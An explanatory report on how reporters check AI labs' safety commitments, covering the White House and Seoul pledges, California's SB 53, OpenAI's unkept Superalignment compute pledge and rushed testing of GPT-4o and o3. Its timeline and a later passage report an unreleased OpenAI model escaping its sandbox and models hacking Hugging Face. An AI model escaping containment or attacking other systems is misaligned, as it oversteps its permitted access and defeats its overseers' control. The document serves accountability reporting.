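# Reporting on safety team departures and unkept safety commitments at AI labs

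## What have AI labs promised, and how do reporters check a promise?

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The labs most often in the news are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers and makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk and makes Grok; and Meta, which owns Facebook. Since 2023, all five have made safety commitments, which are public statements that they will or will not do something to limit harm from their AI. Over the same period, journalists have reported that some labs disbanded safety teams, shortened testing or rewrote their safety rules, and that safety staff resigned in public. In most of these stories, reporters compare what a company said it would do with what it did.

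Companies make such promises for several reasons. One is that they think their own products could be dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that AI much more intelligent than people could lead to human extinction, and that the company had no way yet of controlling such a system. The announcement also invited researchers to apply for jobs, so the promise probably helped with hiring. Governments wanted something in place while they worked on laws. And a lab that spends money on safety has a reason to want its rivals to do the same. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the market pushes the others to follow.

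### The kinds of commitment

The simplest kind of promise is a pledge of resources. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then (mostly specialised chips) to controlling AI more intelligent than people. Although the pledge includes a number, the records needed to check it are inside the company.

Promises to governments are public and more formal. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with President Biden's administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them. The companies would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), work toward sharing information about risks, guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who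 report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on new models, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

A reporter who finds that a lab published no safety report for a new model has to first check whether the promise applied to that model. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the threshold became the signatory's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive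 order on AI but left the companies' promises in place.

The second big set of promises came at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than the White House commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which a risk from its models would become intolerable. A company that could not keep risks below those thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK announcement.

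That promise is strong, but it is weakened by letting each company set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The signatories also kept the right to change their approach, provided that they publicly explain the change and their reasons. A lab that weakens its framework may therefore still be keeping to the Seoul text, but only if it gives that explanation. This is one reason to distinguish unmet commitments from withdrawn ones, which headlines tend to conflate. An unmet commitment is still in force, but the lab did not fulfil its terms. A withdrawn commitment no longer binds the lab, because the lab removed or weakened it, openly or not.

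A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it will apply. The usual example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year. Frameworks are usually more specific than promises to governments, but the company writes the rules, decides what they mean in a given case and can amend them.

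Labs have also promised to publish system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks released at or near launch (Google calls its version a model card). The sixth White House commitment calls for a report of this kind for every significant new public release within scope, and the report should include the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. This is the easiest kind of promise for an outsider to check, since the document is either on the company's website or not. However, the White House text gives no deadline, so people can disagree about whether a card published some weeks after the model keeps the promise.

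The loosest commitments are usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, and statements of principle. In its 2018 AI Principles, for instance, Google listed weapons among the uses of AI it would not pursue. Reporters can check a ban on a named use much more easily than a general aim. The government texts also contain many general aims. The seventh White House commitment, for example, includes "empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would break it.

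The White House commitments included no test for whether a company had fulfilled them. To grade the 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, Wang and three co-authors split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53% overall, but only 17% on protecting model weights. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A zero therefore means that they found no adequate public proof, not that the company broke the commitment. The companies had promised to publish proof only in the sixth commitment.

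### What happens to a lab that breaks its word

Most of these promises carry no automatic consequence if a lab breaks them. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story from the day of the announcement, noted that the deal left open who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Wang and colleagues made the same criticism two years later.

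Older laws may still apply to some broken promises. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) explains that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against materially misleading claims about a consumer product. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through tort law, which lets people sue over harm. Both approaches seem more likely to work for a false claim about a product, or for an accident, than for a pledge about staff or chips.

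Among AI labs' promises, safety frameworks have moved furthest toward binding law. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, according to the comparison with American rules in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A lab can meet the law's transparency duty by including the required information in its system cards, which were once voluntary.

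The penalties are small for companies of this size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) puts the maximum at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and adds that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to lower the maximum from $10 million, and also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

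New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has since passed its own law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In the European Union, a lab can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. These laws matter to reporters because, since the start of 2026, a lab that ignores its own framework may have broken the law in California as well as its word.

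### Where the claims in a news story come from

Reporters can check some promises from outside the labs. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Reporters could check this promise because it was public, its date had passed, and someone at the institute knew whether the access had been given.

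Usually only insiders know how a lab divides its computing power or how many days its testers had, and they may lose their jobs by talking, so much of this coverage relies on unnamed sources. News organisations prefer named ones. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells its journalists to press sources to go on the record, because a named person takes responsibility for the information.

Newsrooms almost always know who their unnamed sources are. The American broadcaster NPR (2025) says that a senior editor there always knows who the person is and how they got the information. Before agreeing to leave out a name, NPR editors ask whether the information is important and unobtainable elsewhere, whether the source is in a position to know it, and whether speaking openly could damage the person's life or livelihood (Ashford-Grooms, 2025, *Who said that?*). The Associated Press also requires that the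 material be information, not opinion or speculation (*When is it OK to use anonymous sources?*). The Guardian's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) allows anonymous insults only rarely, since readers cannot assess who is speaking. By these standards, a newspaper can use an unnamed engineer's statement that a team's request for chips was refused, but a statement that the bosses never cared about safety is mostly opinion.

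The wording of an attribution is a clue to how the source knows. *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* (Willison, 2023) examines a New York Times story about OpenAI firing its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three people "who were on the call" had heard the conversation themselves, which makes them stronger sources than people "familiar with" an exchange, who were in a position to hear about it from those directly involved. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* recommends stating how the source knows wherever the source will allow it, for example by saying that the person read the minutes of the meeting.

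Corroboration means getting the same information from another source. AP routinely requires more than one independent source for anonymous material. Reuters will run a story on a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and after special authorisation. Independence can be hard to establish, because six colleagues may all be repeating what one manager told them, and nine out of ten outlets may be citing the tenth.

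Documents are better evidence of what somebody wrote or decided. When a newspaper says it "viewed" an email, it means that a source showed it the email. Willison thinks reporters who have seen an email this way will often do without a second source. Readers still depend on the reporter's choice of extracts. AP asks its journalists to describe, as far as they can, how they obtained leaked documents.

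Reporters request comment before publication. Under the Guardian's code, journalists must make every effort to put allegations to their subject, and the more serious the allegation, the stronger the duty. Reporters can then check closely what the reply leaves unanswered. For example, when Computer Weekly asked the British government on the day of the Seoul announcement whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access to models, the government replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

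Readers can learn a lot about the evidence for a claim from how it is attributed. Fortune (2024), for example, reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received its promised compute, and attributed this to "a half-dozen sources familiar with the Superalignment team's work". Six people is good corroboration by the standards of any newsroom above, but "familiar with" leaves open whether they belonged to the team. That sentence cites no document, so the claim rests on what the six told the magazine, and its strength depends on how they knew.

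### Timeline

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team and its pledge of compute.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies agree to the White House commitments.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies sign, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
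- November 2023: OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman, who soon returns as chief executive.
- 17 May 2024: Superalignment co-leader Jan Leike explains his resignation in public, and Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has dissolved the team, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments.
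- 21 May 2024: Fortune reports that the Superalignment team never got its compute.
- July 2024: The Washington Post reports that OpenAI squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week; OpenAI denies cutting corners, as the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) relates.
- February 2025: Google drops the passage on weapons from its AI Principles.
- 7 February 2025: Britain adds further signatories to the Seoul list, on the page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
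- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- February 2026: Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- August 2026: OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its own models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, reports Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.
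- September 2026: The local news site Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack, in an article by Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.
- 10 November 2026: The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, publishes a study of how California is implementing SB 53, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*.

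## Did OpenAI give its Superalignment team the compute it promised?

The insiders who spoke to TechCrunch, Fortune and the New Yorker all said the team did not get the compute it was promised. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to settle, because the company set no public schedule for the compute and later described the pledge as a commitment to safety work in general.

### What the pledge covered

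On 5 July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on what it called superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI far more capable than any person to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the new Superalignment team. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

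The phrase "secured to date" limits the pledge to the computing power that OpenAI already had, or had arranged to get, by July 2023. If OpenAI kept adding chips, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be a shrinking share of its total.

Many readers probably missed the cut-off date in OpenAI's pledge. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted a tweet Leike wrote at the time, "20% of compute is not a small amount", which omits the date. The South China Morning Post rearranged the pledge's wording to say that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could include chips due for delivery as late as 2027. Ten months later, Wired wrote that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, in a passage included in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Long-Term AI Risk Team Has Disbanded*.

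OpenAI also didn't say how much of the compute the team would get each year. Its research plan gives some reason to expect that most would come late. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good as a person at alignment research, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute" to work on aligning superintelligence. It first had to develop a way of training such a system, look for problems in the system's behaviour and internal workings, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them. These earlier steps also need compute, but perhaps far less than the final stage.

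It is also unclear whether the compute was for the team alone. The announcement opens by introducing the team and then assigns the 20% to "this effort", which sounds like the team's own work. Further down, OpenAI assigns the compute to the problem, calls the team its "chief basic research bet", and says it expects many teams to contribute. Wired, Fortune and the New Yorker all described the pledge as one to the team. That is a fair reading of the opening lines, but OpenAI later relied on a broader reading.

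### How the team ended

On 14 May 2024, news broke that Sutskever was leaving. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May, and on 17 May he published a critical thread that included a complaint about compute. By the end of that day, several outlets had reported that the team no longer existed.

News outlets disagree about who had the story first. Fortune (2024) credited Bloomberg the same day. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* credited Wired "and other outlets" with the first confirmation. Bloomberg's report, which also ran as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), is timestamped 7:02 pm UTC, about noon in San Francisco, but a "(1)" after the headline suggests it is an updated version. The order hardly affects the strength of the evidence. OpenAI explained its decision to dissolve the team to Bloomberg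 and confirmed it to Wired, so this part of the story does not depend on unnamed sources.

The timing of the decision is less clear. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team after its two leaders left. But Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said it had begun folding the team's work into its other research "weeks ago". Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), in Fortune, reports that OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members only after Leike's resignation that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI had started to move the work elsewhere before it formally closed the team. In that case, Leike and Sutskever left a team that the company was already breaking up, and their departures were less of a reason for its closure than the headlines made it seem.

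OpenAI said it broke up the team because safety work would do more good as part of all its research. Axios noted that Google and Meta had defended similar reorganisations in the same way, while critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work resources and a say in decisions. A dedicated team also makes a promise of resources easier to check, because its members know what they asked for and what they got. Once they were spread around the company, they would have found it much harder to tell how much compute alignment research was receiving.

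### What insiders told reporters about compute

The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* retells a TechCrunch report that the promised compute never came and that the team could not do its job properly as a result. TechCrunch's only source was an unnamed member of the team. A team member is well placed to know whether the compute arrived, but one unnamed person's account is weak evidence of how the whole company divided its computing power.

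The team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and its allocation was far below 20%, according to a Fortune story of 21 May 2024 that drew on about six sources. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. The sources said executives routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

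These details make the account more credible than a percentage alone would, because they include a procedure that should have left records and the names of two executives who could have denied their part in it. OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence, since a company may have commercial reasons not to discuss its chips. The sources also had reasons to be unhappy, and some may have belonged to a team that OpenAI had just closed. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the shares they had earned, which the company's exit agreements put at risk.

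Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. One source disputed this timeline, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

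That disagreement affects how to judge OpenAI's intentions. If the shortage resulted mostly from the boardroom fight, the company may have meant to keep its promise and lost interest after the team's champion left. That is harder to believe if the team was short of compute from its first months. On either account, the team did not get its 20%.

The team did receive some compute. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

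No one published a figure for nearly two years. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* that the team actually got between one and two per cent of the company's compute, citing four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher on the team told Farrow and Marantz that most of this compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips.

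"Worked on or closely with the team" is a better attribution than Fortune's "familiar with" because it shows how the four people knew. Adding them to Fortune's half-dozen sources and TechCrunch's one to get eleven witnesses would be a mistake, because the team had only about 25 members and the same people may well have talked to more than one publication.

The researchers believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. Farrow and Marantz placed the denial directly after the sentence about hardware, so it seems to concern why the team got poor chips rather than the figure of one to two per cent.

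The most damaging detail in the same passage is that when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Farrow and Marantz paraphrased the remark and did not cite a source for it in that sentence. Leike, whom they interviewed and quoted by name, is an obvious possible source, but he was a party to the dispute. If Murati did say it, one of the executives who decided on the team's requests did not expect OpenAI to keep its commitment.

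The New Yorker put the value of the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. If 20% of the compute stock was worth $1 billion, 1% to 2% of the same stock was worth $50 million to $100 million. A defender of OpenAI could reasonably say that this is a lot of money for a group of 25 people. But the company had used the larger number to persuade people to stay, and Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". The shortfall is so bad, according to thezvi, because OpenAI came up with the promise itself, people acted on it, and an executive then told them that it had never been realistic.

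### Which readings the figures rule out

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these are. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. The company would then owe these amounts:

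| Schedule | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Back-loaded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The largest total, 80 units, is 20% of the 400 units of computing the chips can do in four years. The two smaller totals come from taking 20% of a single year's computing and spreading it over four years.

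Now compare the one to two per cent that the New Yorker reported. If that was a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, the amount depends on how fast the company was growing. With a total still at 100 units a year, the team would have received 1 to 2 units a year. If the total had doubled to 200, it would have received 2 to 4, and if it had tripled to 300, 3 to 6. (The team lasted only ten months, but that reduces what OpenAI owed and what it delivered in the same proportion.)

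All of these amounts are far below 20 units. A 2% share would have reached 20 units only if OpenAI's total compute had averaged ten times its July 2023 level during the team's short existence. If the four people were roughly right, OpenAI was not giving the team 20% each year.

It is less clear whether OpenAI met the schedule of 5% a year. The team would have fallen short if OpenAI's total compute stayed level or doubled, but if the total tripled, a share of about 1.7% or more would have been enough. The reported figures make it less likely that OpenAI met this schedule but don't rule it out. Settling the question would require knowing OpenAI's total compute between July 2023 and May 2024.

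Fortune's evidence does not settle the question either. All of Kahn's sources said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, but that would also be true if OpenAI had been spreading the 20% evenly over four years, at 5% a year. The headline's claim that OpenAI "never delivered" matched the team's experience, but it came early as a verdict on the pledge, with more than three of the four years still to run.

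The back-loaded schedule is still entirely possible. If the team was due 1 unit in its first year and got between 1 and 6, it was on or ahead of schedule. If the plan was to start at 2% instead, the final year would fall to 14 units, and the team would have been behind only if it got less than 2.

The shortfall would be large however fast OpenAI grew if "secured" included contracts for future chips and those contracts covered all the growth that followed. OpenAI would then have owed the team a fifth of all its compute, and a team with one to two per cent would have received at most a tenth of what it was owed. The South China Morning Post's wording fits this interpretation, but the announcement's fits it less well.

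If the insiders were counting chips, and the complaint about old chips is right, the team's share of the actual computing was even lower than one to two per cent, since old chips do less. But OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, so it could have kept the pledge in 2024 or 2025 with hardware that was out of date by then.

The arithmetic is consistent with OpenAI having planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, but such a plan is hard to believe. The company could have told the team about it when the team's leaders complained. Fortune's source said the team heard nothing of the kind, and Murati reportedly answered that the commitment was unrealistic, not that the compute would come later.

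The back-loaded schedule is even harder to defend because OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 and so cannot give it the 17 units scheduled for 2026–27. Every schedule in the table totals at least 20 units, and in these examples the team had received at most 6. OpenAI therefore failed on all three schedules if it promised the compute to the team. If it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment work by anyone, it has until July 2027 to deliver it.

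### What OpenAI told the senators

Two months after the Fortune story, five US senators sent Altman a letter dated 22 July 2024 (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). In the first of twelve questions, they asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. In a footnote, they cited OpenAI's announcement and Fortune's story.

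OpenAI replied on 31 July in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. NDTV reported that the company would continue to uphold its promise. Kwon interpreted the commitment as covering more than one team, writing that it "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman repeated this on X on 1 August, prefacing it with "as we said last july".

The wording had in fact changed a good deal in a year, and the senators were responsible for some of that:

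| Version | 20% of what? | For what? | Over what period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by then | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | Several years |
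| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Kwon had a point about the team. The announcement assigned the compute to a problem and said that many teams would contribute, which allows for spending outside the Superalignment team. Anyone who read only the opening lines could fairly have concluded otherwise, and OpenAI appears to have done little to correct them until after it had closed the team.

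The pledge does not cover spending on AI safety in general. In the same announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. Under Kwon's version, all of that existing work could count toward the 20%, so OpenAI could meet all or much of the pledge without giving any more chips to the problem the pledge was about. The senators made this reading easier by asking about "research on AI safety."

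The best defence of the change is that the two kinds of work overlap. In their reply to Leike in May 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for rigorous testing and for learning from experience with real systems. Kahn described this as a shift from theoretical work on making future models safe to testing the models under development. Someone who agrees with Altman and Brockman may think that testing today's models is the best way to prepare for superintelligence, and that the compute used for it should count toward the promise. That view is reasonable, but OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team on a different one. It wrote in 2023 that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

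The reply therefore changed the scope of the pledge. The original text could be read as covering the whole company rather than one team, but widening the purpose from superintelligence alignment to all safety work made it a new and weaker commitment. OpenAI withdrew the original commitment while maintaining that nothing had changed.

Altman's post made the pledge sound bigger in one respect, because "at least 20% of the computing resources", with no cut-off date, could easily be taken to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI has. In the earlier example, where the company's total triples to 300 units a year, a fifth of everything would be 60 units a year. The 2023 pledge would require 20 units on the most demanding schedule in the table and 5 on the schedule of 5% a year. NDTV also wrote of 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", although Kwon had specified the resources the company "had secured".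 Kwon's passage on the pledge didn't say how much OpenAI had spent so far or describe any of the steps the senators had asked about.

A similar number came up in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported for Time that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The next day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the company's estimate of the extra computing its new monitoring requires. That 20% is unrelated to the stock of chips OpenAI had in July 2023. Still, monitoring is plainly a "safety effort", so OpenAI could count it toward the pledge under Altman's 2024 wording. Under the 2023 wording, it could do so only by arguing that monitoring its current models helps to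 solve the alignment of superintelligence.

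## What did reports of rushed safety testing and late safety reports establish?

Besides pledging resources for research, the labs have promised to test their models before release and to publish the results. Reporters have shown fairly well that OpenAI rushed the testing of some models, but not that it released a dangerous model as a result. Late and missing safety reports are easier to prove, and disputes about them are mostly over what the company had promised.

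### What testers do, and why it takes time

Before a model launches, testers try to find out what harm it could do. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that his team built tests of whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the American and British AI safety institutes gave OpenAI's o1 model practical research tasks in biology when they examined it.

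Some safety tests are sets of questions that a computer can run and mark quickly, but others are slow. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of a model, testers may fine-tune it, which means training a copy further on specialised material such as virology data. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that this takes custom datasets and outside experts. Someone then has to study the results, and engineers need time to fix any problems.

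Some dangers also take time to find. One person familiar with GPT-4's testing told the Financial Times that testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework for safety. Three unnamed people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the tests. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three complained that it did so "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

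The most useful source in the story is a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, who defended the work. He confirmed that the tests took place in one week. He said that was enough time to complete them, but that the schedule was "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach. He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also did dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time for this work.

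The fallback plan makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI could have held the party and launched a model even if the new version had failed. Whether its leaders would have switched models at the last minute is unknown, because they never had to.

OpenAI and its critics agreed about the week of testing but disagreed about whether it was enough. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but admitted that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future. Nobody in the story claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous, and the employees who complained had expected it to pass the tests. OpenAI said at launch that it had run evaluations throughout training and that more than 70 outside experts had tested the model, so the week may cover only the last round of tests.

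The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggested that either OpenAI was reckless or its managers thought the risks of current AI were exaggerated. The staff's expectation that the model would pass suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that people hurry a test when they think they know the result. But a company that has promised to test its models rigorously can't rely on that expectation, because testing is meant to reveal when it is wrong.

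The White House commitments, which the Post used as its standard, call for testing but set no minimum length, so a one-week test can satisfy them.

Fortune later reported that OpenAI's staff had "just nine days" to test GPT-4o before its launch, rather than the Post's week, citing unnamed sources (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). The two figures may describe the same period, since five working days with a weekend on either side make nine days. Or the Post may have counted only the time spent running tests, while Fortune counted the whole period up to launch, including the time for studying the results. Neither outlet said when its count began. The difference hardly matters, since both figures are very short for a model that needed human evaluators in several cities.

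### "Just days" for o3

Eight people told the Financial Times that testers had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with months in the past, according to *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (11 April 2025). ZDNet's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) described the eight as OpenAI staff or outside testers. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but some testers of o3, which had not yet been released, had less than a week. One tester said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The word "reckless" in the headline of City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* also came from a tester.

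OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

The six months reported for testing GPT-4 and the few days reported for o3 may not measure the same thing. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, and testers were still working out what to look for. By the time of o3, OpenAI had tested o1 and o3-mini, which work in a similar way, and could reuse many of the same tests. A set of questions that took weeks to write may take only hours to run on the next model, though o3 was also more capable, so there was more to find. The testers also differed, and an outside tester who had three days can't tell how long the company had, because a company can test a model for weeks before giving outsiders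 access. The six months for GPT-4 may also include time OpenAI spent fixing problems.

A shorter test is not always a weaker one, because testers can check for a known danger on the first day. That doesn't help with dangers nobody has seen before, so the discovery two months into GPT-4's testing is still a good reason to worry. More time also doesn't help if the tests don't cover the problem. Adler wrote that OpenAI missed ChatGPT's flattery of its users in 2025 because it hadn't tested for flattery at all.

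The Financial Times also reported two complaints about what OpenAI tested, which are easier to check than how many days the testing took. One was that OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse but, according to the newspaper, had done so only with older, less capable models. The Decoder pointed to OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, which includes a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o on one biological task and none for newer models. Adler made his criticism conditional, saying that "if it is not following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know". OpenAI answered that there is no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it documents its methods, but this answer did not deny the complaint. If the commitment covered the newer models, this is the closest the reporting comes to showing an unmet commitment, regardless of how long OpenAI spent testing.

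The other complaint came from a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said the company tested "checkpoints", versions saved during training, and then released something different. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* confirms the practice, listing a "near-final checkpoint" among the versions tested and warning that the released model's exact scores may vary. Months earlier, Zvi had argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the published results for o1 did not come from the version customers got. In a post quoted in *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, an OpenAI engineer who posts as roon blamed the pace of progress, which meant writing more system cards. How much this matters depends on how much training comes after the test. A few last adjustments probably change little, but a long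 final round of training could give a model new abilities.

According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group later concluded that o3 was below the "High" risk threshold in all three categories it tracks. This can't settle the dispute, because the group relied on the same tests that the critics thought were too hasty.

Five days after the Financial Times story, Adler used his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, to propose a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced models. Reporters could then compare the testers' accounts with a set minimum. Without one, they can show that a test was short but not that it was shorter than the company had promised.

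### Approvals that OpenAI's board thought it had

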